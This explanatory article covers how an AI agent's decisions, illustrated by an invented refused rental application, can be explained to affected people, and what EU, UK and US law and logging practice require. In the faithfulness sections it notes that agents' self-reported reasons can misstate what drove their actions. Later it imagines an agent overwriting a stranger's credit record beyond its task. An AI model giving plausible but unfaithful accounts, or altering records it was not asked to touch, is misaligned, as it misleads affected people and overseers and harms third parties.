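# Explaining an AI agent's decision and its reasons to the people it affects

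## What it means to explain an agent's decision

An AI agent is a system built on a language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own. The agent pursues a task over several steps, with little or no human approval of each step, and acts through tools that let it open web pages, update a customer database, send an email or make a payment. Organisations now use agents to turn down applications, suspend accounts and change records, and some agents act on computer systems that belong to other people. The people affected often want to know why the agent acted as it did, including people who never dealt with it. An explanation of an agent's decision describes, in terms a person can follow, how the agent got from its inputs to its action.

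The term "agent" has no settled definition. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 widely used products, requires four properties drawn from earlier work. An agent must make consequential decisions without constant input from its user. It must work towards a broad goal by planning, which in practice means making at least three calls to outside tools without step-by-step instructions. It must also be able to change something in its environment and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. The index adds that words like "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and imply no human-like intention. Similarly, an agent's "reasons" are the inputs, rules and processing that produced its action, regardless of any text the agent generates about them.

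An agent's decision can involve several parties. The provider builds or supplies the AI system. The deployer uses the system under its own authority and is accountable for the agent's decisions. The user, if there is one, instructs the agent and is often an employee of the deployer. The affected person bears some consequence of the decision, whether or not she dealt with the agent. A downstream system is software or another agent that takes the decision as input and acts on it.

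In practice, these roles can be hard to separate. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues catalogued, 13 were platforms for automating business work, and some agents on such platforms start when an email arrives or a database entry changes and run without human involvement. The platform company cannot foresee every use and the business cannot inspect the model, so neither fully understands the agent they have jointly made. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on accountability for language-model applications, identifies another group between provider and deployer, the integrators, who connect a model to data, instructions and tools. The person affected by a decision may not even know that an agent took part. For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for telling users or third parties that they are dealing with AI.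 They read documentation and did not test the products, so some of the 21 may disclose more than their documents show.

### A refused rental application

Take an invented case with simple numbers. A woman applies to rent a flat at €1,000 a month. The landlord's agent gathers her documents, finds that she earns €2,400 a month, and requests her credit score and payment history from a credit agency. The credit agency has an agent of its own, which returns a score of 55 and two missed payments. The landlord's agent then applies the landlord's scoring rule and writes the reply:

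Points = 20 × (income ÷ rent) + 0.4 × credit score − 10 × missed payments

The landlord accepts anyone with 60 points or more. The applicant gets 50, so she is rejected. But one of the two missed payments counted against her belongs to someone else with the same name. If that payment were removed and her credit score stayed at 55, she would get 60 points and be accepted.

| | With two missed payments | Without the namesake's |
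|---|---|---|
| Income: 20 × (2,400 ÷ 1,000) | +48 | +48 |
| Credit score: 0.4 × 55 | +22 | +22 |
| Missed payments: 10 points each | −20 | −10 |
| Total | 50 | 60 |
| Outcome | No | Yes |

The landlord deploys one agent and the credit agency deploys the other. The applicant, the affected person, has had no contact with the credit agency's agent. The rule is transparent and needs only simple arithmetic, and the landlord's agent applied it correctly. The refusal is still hard to explain well, because the error came from another organisation before the calculation began.

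### Four questions inside "why"

When an applicant asks "Why did you turn me down?", she may be asking what caused the refusal, what justified it, why she was refused when she expected to be accepted, or who is accountable for it. A true answer to one of these questions may be useless to her if she meant another.

Most technical work on explanation concerns causes. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) defines an explanation as a description, in terms a person can interpret, of how a decision-maker took particular inputs and reached a particular conclusion. An observer should be able to tell from it how far a given input determined the result. That is a fairly limited task for a model that makes one prediction from one set of inputs, but an agent has a longer history to explain. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, describe this history as a trajectory,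 a sequence of internal states, actions and observations in which an early mistake can carry through to the end. In the rental case, for example, an account of the scoring step alone would reveal no error. They also examined logs of agents at work on two benchmarks and found that failures to keep track of the state of the task were 2.7 times as prevalent in failed runs as in successful ones. A language model labelled these failures from the logs alone, so the figure depends on how well it interpreted them.

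Someone who asks for a justification is asking to be shown that the refusal was right. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) follows legal usage, in which an explanation identifies the main factors behind a decision, and a justification includes that explanation and adds why the decision was the right and just one. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, separates the two more sharply. Writing about credit scoring, he borrows a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery (how someone arrived at a conclusion) and the context of justification (what supports it). People expect a judge to give the facts of the case, the relevant legal and contractual provisions, and an argument that connects them, not a record of firing neurons. Górski concludes that consumers need this kind of justification, and that formulas and numerical weights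 are of little use to them.

He is probably right about the weights. But the rental case shows what goes wrong when a justification is separated from what caused the decision. "Our standard requires 60 points, and two missed payments leave you below it" contains facts, a rule and an argument. It reads well, but it fails because one of the facts is false. Finding the error requires tracing the second missed payment back to the credit agency, and from there to the namesake.

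The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) separates reasons that favour an act, reasons that motivate it and reasons that explain it. Its example is Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. The alleged infidelity motivates him and his belief in it explains the killing, but nothing favours the killing, because only facts can favour an act. Likewise, the presence of the namesake's missed payment in the file explains the refusal but does not support it. Some philosophers hold that what a person ought to do depends on what she knows or could know, and on that view a landlord who had no cause to doubt the file may have acted reasonably. Even so, the refusal was wrong given all the facts, so the applicant can have a good case for reversal without showing that the landlord was careless.

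Then there is the comparison. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science and found that people do not simply ask why something happened. They ask why it happened instead of something else, which Miller calls the foil. The applicant might have several foils in mind:

- If she means "rather than accept me", the answer is that she fell ten points short, which is what the namesake's payment cost her.
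- If she means "rather than the other applicant with my salary", the answer lies in whatever differs between the two files.
- If she means "rather than ring me up and ask", no score will answer her, because the answer lies in how the landlord set up the agent.

*Accountability of AI Under the Law* includes such comparisons. Besides the main factors in a decision, it lists whether changing one factor would have changed the decision and why two similar cases came out differently. Comparisons also make explaining easier. *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Lipton's observation that one need only understand the difference between two cases, without knowing every cause of either. However, someone writing a letter in advance has to guess the foil, meaning the alternative the recipient has in mind.

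Miller's other findings bear on what that letter should contain. People seldom want the complete cause of an event; they select one or two causes, with some bias, and treat those as the explanation. Statistical generalisations leave them unsatisfied unless a cause comes with them, so "applicants with missed payments more often fall behind on rent" would do little to satisfy the applicant. Explanation is also social, so a good explainer fits it to what the listener already believes. The applicant knows about the one payment she really did miss. If the letter says only "missed payments", she may think of that one, accept the refusal and never learn of the other.

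### Who has to answer

The remaining sense of "why" is a demand that somebody account for the decision. The usual definition of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Bovens (2007) was writing about the institutions of the European Union and wanted a definition narrow enough to check against real arrangements. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single person. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

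Bovens requires that an actor could face consequences, because otherwise the actor is only providing information. The consequences need not be formal or imposed by the forum itself. For example, an ombudsman with no power to punish can still be very effective in getting people redress. On this definition, transparency is not enough for accountability, because publishing a document does not necessarily bring scrutiny from any particular forum. Chaturvedi and colleagues extend the point to AI, arguing that explainability without accountability is description without judgement. Suppose the landlord's website showed every applicant a full breakdown of her points, but nobody read the objections. Even if the breakdown explained a refusal well, the landlord would not be accountable to anyone for it.

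Follow-up questions matter as much as the agent's first account. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) illustrates this with a fictional earthquake in which a robot delivers supplies hours late. Its operator asks for an account and gets the robot's route. Several questions later, the operator learns that the robot hit an obstacle missing from its map. It had not requested a new survey because a standing rule allowed one only when the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The operator then changes the rule. A one-way notice would have stopped at the robot's first answer, which mentioned neither the obstacle nor the rule.

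Cranefield and Oren want software agents to take part in such exchanges, both giving accounts and demanding them. That seems reasonable for the informing and questioning stages. But organisations have to be involved in the remedies, which Cranefield and Oren list as correcting the error, paying compensation, sanctioning those responsible and preventing a recurrence. An agent could recalculate the applicant's score, but a person or an organisation has to pay her. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, similarly says in its *Tech futures* report on agentic AI that organisations remain responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop, deploy or integrate. It also lists among the new risks the difficulty of determining who is responsible for what along the supply chain. In the rental case, the landlord is responsible for the refusal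 and the credit agency for the file, and the applicant may need to deal with both.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is "faithful" if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's output, and "plausible" if people find it convincing. An explanation can have either property without the other, so one that satisfies every reader may still misreport the decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, took both terms from earlier work and argued that researchers often conflate them and should evaluate faithfulness separately.

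Suppose the landlord's agent had written, "Your employment history is too short." This explanation would be wholly unfaithful, since the rule has no term for employment history, but the applicant might well believe it because landlords care about such things. "Your income is too low for this rent" is harder to classify. The rule did count income, and a higher income would have made up the shortfall, but the sentence leaves out the missed payments. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree for much the same reason. Any explanation leaves something out, so the practical question is whether it is faithful enough for its use.

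"Two missed payments took 20 points off your score" is faithful even though one of the payments is not hers, because it describes how the decision was made, including the mistake. The applicant needs the faithful explanation because it lets her find the error. The explanation about employment history would lead her to collect letters from former employers instead. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there.

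Readers cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful to how the model works by judging how good it looks. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that readers who understood the model well enough to do that would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon make better decisions with the highlights, even though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) treats usefulness as a separate quality, alongside faithfulness and plausibility. An explanation such as "Information from a credit agency lowered your score" might be faithful and perfectly clear but still give the applicant nothing to check.

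An agent's plausible explanation is easy to mistake for a faithful one, because the system that made the decision can also write fluently about why. Chaduvula and colleagues caution that this self-reported reasoning can differ from what drove the behaviour, especially when tool results or stored information dominate the later steps. In the rental case, anyone with the formula can check the letter against it. When the language model itself weighs up the application, there is no such formula, so researchers have to test for faithfulness in other ways.

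### What each party needs to know

Górski argues that no single explanation can serve developers, auditors, oversight boards and customers at once. He warns in particular against giving individuals system-wide figures. Overall, a model may put half its weight on income, while credit history decides a particular person's case.

The applicant needs to know which facts decided her application. Whatever the law requires the landlord to disclose, she can do little unless she knows that the agent counted two missed payments, which payments they were, that the record came from the credit agency, and that she would have got the flat with one fewer missed payment. She also needs to know who can correct the record and who can reopen the application, since these are different organisations.

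The landlord needs to know that the agent applied the rule as written, and how far to trust the credit agency's reports. The landlord has lost a tenant who met the standard, and the applicant's complaint may be the first sign of the mistake, because the refusal otherwise looks like any other.

For a regulator, one refusal is mainly evidence of a possible wider problem. The regulator has to find out whether the credit agency regularly mixes up people with the same name, how many refusals have resulted, whether the scoring rule is itself acceptable, and which organisation had the authority and the means to prevent the error. Even a faithful letter to the applicant cannot answer these questions. The regulator needs records from both organisations and has to compare many cases.

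A tenant-screening system that receives the refusal needs data its software can act on, not a letter. The data should show that the 50 points depend on a payment record from the credit agency and that the applicant disputes an entry in it. If the landlord later reverses the decision, the system also needs an update showing that the refusal no longer stands. Without this information, the next landlord's agent may count the namesake's missed payment against the applicant twice, once in the credit file and once through the refusal it caused.

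## What the law requires people to be told

A person's right to an explanation depends on where she lives, what the decision was about and, in most places, whether a human took a real part in it. Few of the rules mention AI agents. The rules regulate automated decisions in general, so they treat a refusal by an agent much like one by older software.

In the European Union, most of the duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data (information about identifiable people). The duties fall on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. In the rental case, the landlord and the credit agency are each controllers of the data they hold.

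### Duties before and after a decision

The GDPR requires a controller to give a person much the same information when it collects data from her (Article 13), when it obtains data about her from someone else (Article 14), and when she asks (Article 15). The controller has to tell her that it makes automated decisions, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe what such a decision could mean for her. The landlord must therefore give every applicant a general notice about the scoring agent, but an applicant has to ask for an explanation of her own refusal, with her own figures.

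Article 15 also entitles the applicant to a copy of her data and, if the data did not come from her, to any available information about their source. These rights apply even if the controller has automated nothing. She can use them to learn from the landlord that the record of missed payments came from the credit agency, and then to get her file from the agency.

The duty to explain the logic applies to decisions covered by Article 22. That article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), whose interpretation of EU law binds national courts, treats this as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody objects. Such a decision is allowed only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national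 law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The landlord's refusal probably falls under Article 22, since the agent applied the rule and wrote the reply by itself, and failing to get a home is serious. The landlord would then have to argue that an automated decision was necessary for entering into a tenancy. If an employee had studied the file and had real power to accept the applicant, Article 22 would not apply, and the landlord would have no clear duty under the GDPR to explain the logic. The applicant could still see her data and have errors corrected.

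### When a credit score is itself the decision

When two organisations contribute to a refusal, each can say the other is responsible. In the *SCHUFA* case, a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

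If that argument had succeeded, neither organisation could have been made to explain the score, SCHUFA because it had decided nothing, and the lender because it could not explain a score it had not calculated. The CJEU (2023) prevented this by holding that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low.

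The ruling less clearly covers the credit agency in the rental case. The applicant would have passed with the same score and one fewer missed payment, so the landlord did not treat the score alone as decisive. But the agency also supplied the payment history, and the only other inputs to the calculation were her income and the rent. A court could reasonably consider the score and the history together, although *SCHUFA* concerned a calculated probability, and a list of past payments is not one.

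### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU considered what an explanation must contain in a dispute over a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. An Austrian operator refused the contract to a customer, CK, because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her insufficiently creditworthy in an automated assessment. The agency gave CK a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. This information indicated that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the information did not match the facts.

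Such an explanation would be unfaithful, but CK had reason to suspect it because it was also implausible. The operator had just refused CK a €10 contract despite CK's supposedly excellent credit.

Lawyers had long disagreed about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation of an individual decision. The phrase appears in recital 71, which is part of the preamble, but not in the articles. The CJEU settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), finding such a right in Article 15. The right covers how the automated process worked and the result it produced for that person. The controller must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. If the assessment sent to the operator differed from the one described to CK, the agency must therefore explain how it reached the one it sent.

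The judgment also requires the explanation to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person has to be able to understand which of her data the controller used and how. Complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. For credit profiling, the Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, a statement of a small change to the inputs that would have changed the outcome.

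An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted much more, including at least the data, the formula, the value assigned to CK for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the agency would also have had to supply scores produced by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt the expert's list. Its own standard is meant to let people understand a decision well enough to contest it, which is easier to meet but leaves them less able to verify what they are told. CK could use a statement such as "With two more years at your current address, you would have passed" to argue her case, but she could not tell from the statement alone whether it was true.

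The landlord could meet the standard fairly easily. The formula has only three terms, so it is hardly the complex kind the Court had in mind. A short letter could list the points and say that the applicant would have reached 60 with one fewer missed payment. She would rely on her separate right to see and check the data to find out that one payment was not hers.

Decisions are harder to explain when the agent has no fixed formula. Suppose a language model read the whole application and judged it as a human clerk might. A full log of its steps would be too long, and the applicant would learn nothing from its internal numbers. The landlord might not know which principles the model had applied. Under the Court's reasoning, the landlord would still have to explain them, which is a good reason to work out how before deploying the agent.

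### Who decides what is a trade secret

Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had relied on trade secrecy. The Court accepted that trade secrets and other people's personal data can limit what an applicant sees. But a controller that believes the information is protected must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Because the interests must be balanced case by case, the GDPR does not allow a rule like Austria's, which generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business or trade secret.

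An authority or court can also check some things that an applicant cannot. It could compare CK's score with other people's, for example, without giving her their data. But she has to bring a complaint first, and the process can be slow. An Austrian court ruled in CK's favour in October 2019. The CJEU gave its interpretation in February 2025, and the case then had to return to Vienna, because the CJEU does not decide the underlying dispute.

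### The fine on Uber

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for the way it deactivated drivers' accounts. According to the European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's systems temporarily blocked drivers between 2018 and 2022 on suspicion of fraud or because of low customer ratings, and permanently blocked some whose ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were blocked. The authority found that Uber had violated the prohibition on fully automated decisions and had not told drivers enough about its automated decision-making.

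Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, and the Dutch authority handled it because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, attributes the finding to a "complete absence of human intervention" in the deactivations. The Dutch authority had already fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers.

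Uber disputes important parts of the account. *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, describes fraud suspensions that followed when Uber's systems classified drivers as having taken needless detours or accepted trips without intending to complete them. Uber said that these suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent deactivation. It also called the fine disproportionate because it deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes other years and other grounds for deactivation, as well as the fraud suspensions. In a statement carried by ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), Uber also said that it had discontinued the policies years ago. The EDPB's summary confirms that the violations have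 stopped. Uber has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

The authority did not have to establish that any particular driver was honest, but the suspensions show why the information matters. A driver accused of a needless detour may have a simple explanation, such as a closed road, that he can give only if he knows which trip raised the suspicion.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, lets a person obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 86*). It applies when a deployer takes a decision based on output from a "high-risk" AI system listed in Annex III, which includes systems used in employment, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Article 86 covers every entry on that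 list except critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights.

Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 does not require the decision to be fully automated. If a bank employee approves or rejects a loan based on an AI score, the decision would fall outside Article 22 but could still fall under Article 86. Kowalski (2026), in *AI Act*, reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement likewise does not stop a system from being classified as high-risk. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so its main use should be in decisions that people and AI systems make together.

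The Act applies generally from 2 August 2026, and artificialintelligenceact.eu gives that date for Article 86. But in July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed several parts of the Act. The consolidated provisions, reproduced in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, do not list Article 86 among the postponed parts, but they do postpone the first three sections of Chapter III. Those sections contain the rule that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk, which applies for those systems only from 2 December 2027.

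Article 86 formally applies already, but only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes a listed system high-risk does not apply yet. The right therefore probably has no practical effect before 2 December 2027, although this is an inference and none of these texts states it. A claimant could reply that Annex III is already part of the law and that lawmakers could have postponed Article 86 but did not. Lawmakers justified the delay to the high-risk rules mainly by the lack of technical standards and national authorities, and a deployer needs neither to explain a decision. But the postponed rules also exempt some listed systems that pose no significant risk, so without them there is no settled way to tell which listed systems Article 86 covers.

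Under a second provision, the amended Article 111, the Act applies to operators (including deployers) of high-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date only if the systems later undergo significant design changes. Read literally, this would exempt a company from Article 86 even after December 2027 if it keeps using an older, unchanged system. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The exemption's main stated purpose in the AI Omnibus is to give providers more time, so a court might read it more narrowly. It is also unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent counts as a significant design change. If it does, many agents would lose the exemption quickly.

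Even when fully applicable, Article 86 might not help the rental applicant. Annex III lists credit scoring but does not name the selection of private tenants. The credit agency deploys the scoring system, but the landlord decides on the tenancy and may not count as the system's deployer. This resembles the gap that the CJEU closed in *SCHUFA*. The draft guidelines that Kowalski describes would treat several systems as one where their joint outputs influence an individual decision. It is not yet clear whether that would cover systems run by two separate organisations.

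Article 50 of the AI Act also sets a simpler disclosure duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. Kowalski notes that the Commission's guidelines confine this duty to interactions with a human being. So if the landlord's agent corresponds with the applicant, she should learn that it is an AI system. Article 50 does not require anyone to tell her about the credit agency's agent, which dealt only with another agent.

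### Pending changes to the GDPR

A separate proposal, the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR itself. The Commission's November 2025 draft would rewrite Article 22 as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. It would also let a controller rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the same decision. For the landlord, that would remove most of the doubt about whether automation was "necessary".

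The proposal is not yet law. According to Kowalski, a committee of the European Parliament had not yet decided on it in August 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed their position. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that negotiation with the Parliament comes next and that the Council wants to keep the existing definition of personal data. Until the two institutions adopt a common text, Articles 13 to 15 and 22 apply as they stand.

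### Other approaches

EU consumer law and laws outside the EU take different approaches. The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive covers loans to consumers. The United Kingdom has replaced Article 22 in its version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. California has adopted regulations on automated decisions under its consumer privacy law. Two older US federal laws, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Credit Reporting Act, require "adverse-action notices", which tell people that a company has turned them down and give information about why.

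| Law | What triggers the duty | Who owes it | What the person can learn | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 13–15 and 22 | A fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Controller | A general notice; on request, the procedure and principles applied to her data | In force |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on output from a listed high-risk system | Deployer | On request, the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally applicable, but probably without effect until 2 December 2027 |
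| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | Creditor | On request, an explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks | Applicable since 20 November 2026, through national laws |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Controller | Information about the decision | In force since February 2026 |
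| California's regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making on matters such as housing, work or lending | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | A notice before use; on request, the logic and the outcome for her | Applicable from 1 January 2027 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | A refusal of credit | Creditor | The specific principal reasons, or notice of the right to request them | In force |
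| Fair Credit Reporting Act | A refusal based wholly or partly on a consumer report | Whoever used the report, including a landlord | The agency's name, any credit score used, and her right to see and dispute the report | In force |

Whether most of these laws apply depends on how much a human contributed to the decision. In the UK, the test is whether the human involvement was "meaningful", so a clerk who approves every output without thinking should not take a decision outside the rules. In California, similarly, human involvement counts only if the person understands the output, considers other relevant information and has the authority to change the result. The Consumer Credit Directive applies more broadly, whenever automated processing forms part of the assessment. A consumer can obtain an explanation, express her view and ask for a review even if a loan officer made the final decision.

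Article 22 of the EU's GDPR forbids significant automated decisions unless an exception applies. The UK now generally allows them, with tighter limits where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. UK controllers must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British landlord would therefore not need to show that automation was necessary, but would still have to give an applicant a way to challenge the refusal.

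California's regulations on trade secrets favour companies more than EU law does. A Californian business may leave trade secrets out of its answer, whereas *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an EU controller to submit the disputed information to an authority or court. A Californian applicant may therefore receive a less detailed explanation without any official having examined the claim of secrecy.

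The US federal laws are much older and apply whether a person, a formula or an agent makes the decision. Under the regulation that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a creditor that refuses an application has to give specific reasons or tell the applicant that she can request them. The reasons have to identify what counted against her, and saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

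The Fair Credit Reporting Act would probably help the rental applicant most at the outset. A US landlord who refused her because of a credit report would have to name the agency that supplied it and tell her that the agency did not make the decision, and that she could get a free copy of the report and dispute its contents. She would receive this notice without having to ask for an explanation or know that an agent was involved. The notice would not have to include the landlord's formula or tell her that she would have been accepted with one fewer missed payment, but it would direct her to the organisation that had made the mistake. In the EU, she could get both an explanation and her file if she knew to ask the landlord for the explanation and the agency for the file.

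### People who are not the subject of the decision

OQ, CK and the Uber drivers could all invoke the GDPR because a company had used their personal data to make a decision about them. Most of the other laws have a similar limit. Article 86 protects a person "subject to" a decision, adverse-action notices go to the applicant or consumer, and the UK and Californian rules cover decisions about the person whose data the organisation used. When the applicant is refused the flat, her partner, who would have lived there too, has no right under these rules to an explanation.

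This limit matters more for agents than for scoring software, because agents can change things outside the case they are working on. Suppose the landlord's agent, while checking the applicant's file in the credit agency's database, overwrote a stranger's record, and the stranger then lost a mortgage offer. She could ask the bank about its refusal and the credit agency about her file. Incident-reporting laws might require someone to tell her that her data had been altered. But the landlord made no decision about her, so the rules on automated decisions give her no clear right to learn from the landlord why its agent changed her record.

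## What to record when the decision is made

By the time the applicant asks why the landlord refused her, the credit agency may have changed her file, and the landlord may have changed the scoring rule or moved the agent to a newer model. What the landlord can tell her therefore depends on what the agent saved when it made the decision.

The usual record is an event log, a time-ordered list of what the agent did. For the refused application, it might look like this:

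| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | Opened the application |
| 10:02:14 | Read income: €2,400 |
| 10:02:15 | Sent a request to the credit agency |
| 10:02:19 | Received score 55, two missed payments |
| 10:02:20 | Ran the scoring rule: 50 |
| 10:02:21 | Sent the refusal |

Every line is accurate, but the log is not enough to explain the refusal. It leaves out the pass mark, so nobody can tell why 50 points led to a refusal. It also does not identify the two missed payments, or record that the agent took both to be hers and whether it could have asked her about them first.

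Logging more events does not necessarily help. For *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people who delegate work to AI agents every day. Ten of them often watched the agent for mistakes but mostly found its running account of its work illegible, even though, as its users, they knew what they had asked for.

### The fields of a decision record

A decision record is a structured entry for one decision. It holds the things that an event log leaves out, and the landlord's agent could fill it in just before sending the refusal:

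| Field | Entry for the refused application |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Application received on 3 March for the flat at €1,000 a month |
| Authority | The landlord's standing instruction: the agent may accept or refuse without approval |
| Inputs, with source and time | Income €2,400, from the applicant's February payslip; score 55 and two missed payments (entries A and B), from the credit agency at 10:02:19 |
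| Versions | The model, the prompt (the landlord's written instructions to it) and version 4 of the scoring rule |
| Alternatives rejected | Accept: too few points. Ask her about the payments: the instructions do not call for it |
| Assumptions | Both missed payments are the applicant's (not checked) |
| Stated reason | 48 + 22 − 20 = 50 points, below the pass mark of 60 |
| Confidence | Arithmetic: certain. Ownership of the payments: not assessed |
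| Human review | None |
| Action and expected effects | Email the refusal; report it to the tenant-screening system; keep the flat on offer |

The sources let the applicant trace entry B to the credit agency. The times protect the landlord if the agency corrects the applicant's file in May, because a record that lists only "two missed payments" will then look like the landlord's own mistake.

The record should include the version of the rules used, because rules change. If the landlord had raised the pass mark from 50 to 60 the week before the decision, the applicant would have been accepted under the old rule and could reasonably ask why it changed.

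The assumption about the payments is the most useful entry in this record because it shows a reviewer where to look. It is also the hardest to get, because the agent has to notice that it is assuming something, and a reviewer can't tell from the record that an assumption is missing. A single confidence score would make this worse. An agent that reported 99% confidence might be right about the sum without knowing whose payments it was counting.

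A ticked box is not enough to record human review. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies often produce an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It calls for evidence that includes a named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the conditions that trigger a review and how cases are escalated. If no one reviewed the decision, it is useful to record that too, because the applicant's rights under Article 22 of the GDPR depend on whether a human was involved.

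### How much detail to keep

A record this full would be excessive for an agent that sorts holiday photographs. FINOS's *Agent Decision Audit and Explainability*, guidance from an open-source foundation for the financial industry, sets out four tiers:

- Tier 0 keeps little beyond basic security logs. It suits low-stakes work that people check anyway, or cases where a data leak would do more harm than a missing record.
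- Tier 1 keeps the inputs, tool calls and outcomes, so that engineers can reproduce a fault. In FINOS's terms, this covers "what happened" but not "why it happened".
- Tier 2 adds reasoning that the agent writes before each tool call, and confidence and alternatives where feasible. FINOS recommends it for customer-facing decisions.
- Tier 3 adds the full context of the decision and storage that reveals tampering. It is meant for uses such as high-risk financial transactions and fully autonomous systems.

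The landlord's agent deals with customers and works alone, so it would need Tier 2 and arguably Tier 3. Both tiers cost more because the model has to generate extra text. FINOS also warns that some model companies hide part of a model's reasoning from their customers, who therefore cannot keep a complete record at any price. The guidance includes no measurements of whether fuller records lead to better explanations.

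### Reasons written before and after the action

Suppose the agent records "50 points, below 60" before sending the refusal. The applicant complains, and the landlord discovers the namesake's payment. The landlord cannot now claim to have refused her for a short employment history without contradicting the agent's record. If the agent records its reason only after the complaint, it can choose whichever reason looks best by then.

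Writing down a reason before an agent acts commits the agent to that explanation, but doesn't ensure that it accurately describes what caused the action. Even a model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before acting, is an imperfect guide to the cause. An explanation written afterward may be more accurate if engineers have tested which inputs changed the result.

Two proposed formats for agent records address this question of timing. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires within six months. These two are individual submissions, and the IETF has not adopted either as a standard. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common logging format. *Signed Decision Records for Agent Authorization* (B, 2026) sets out what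 such records can and cannot prove. Both authors are affiliated with companies in the field, and B's draft mentions a patent disclosure that covers some of its material on royalty-free terms.

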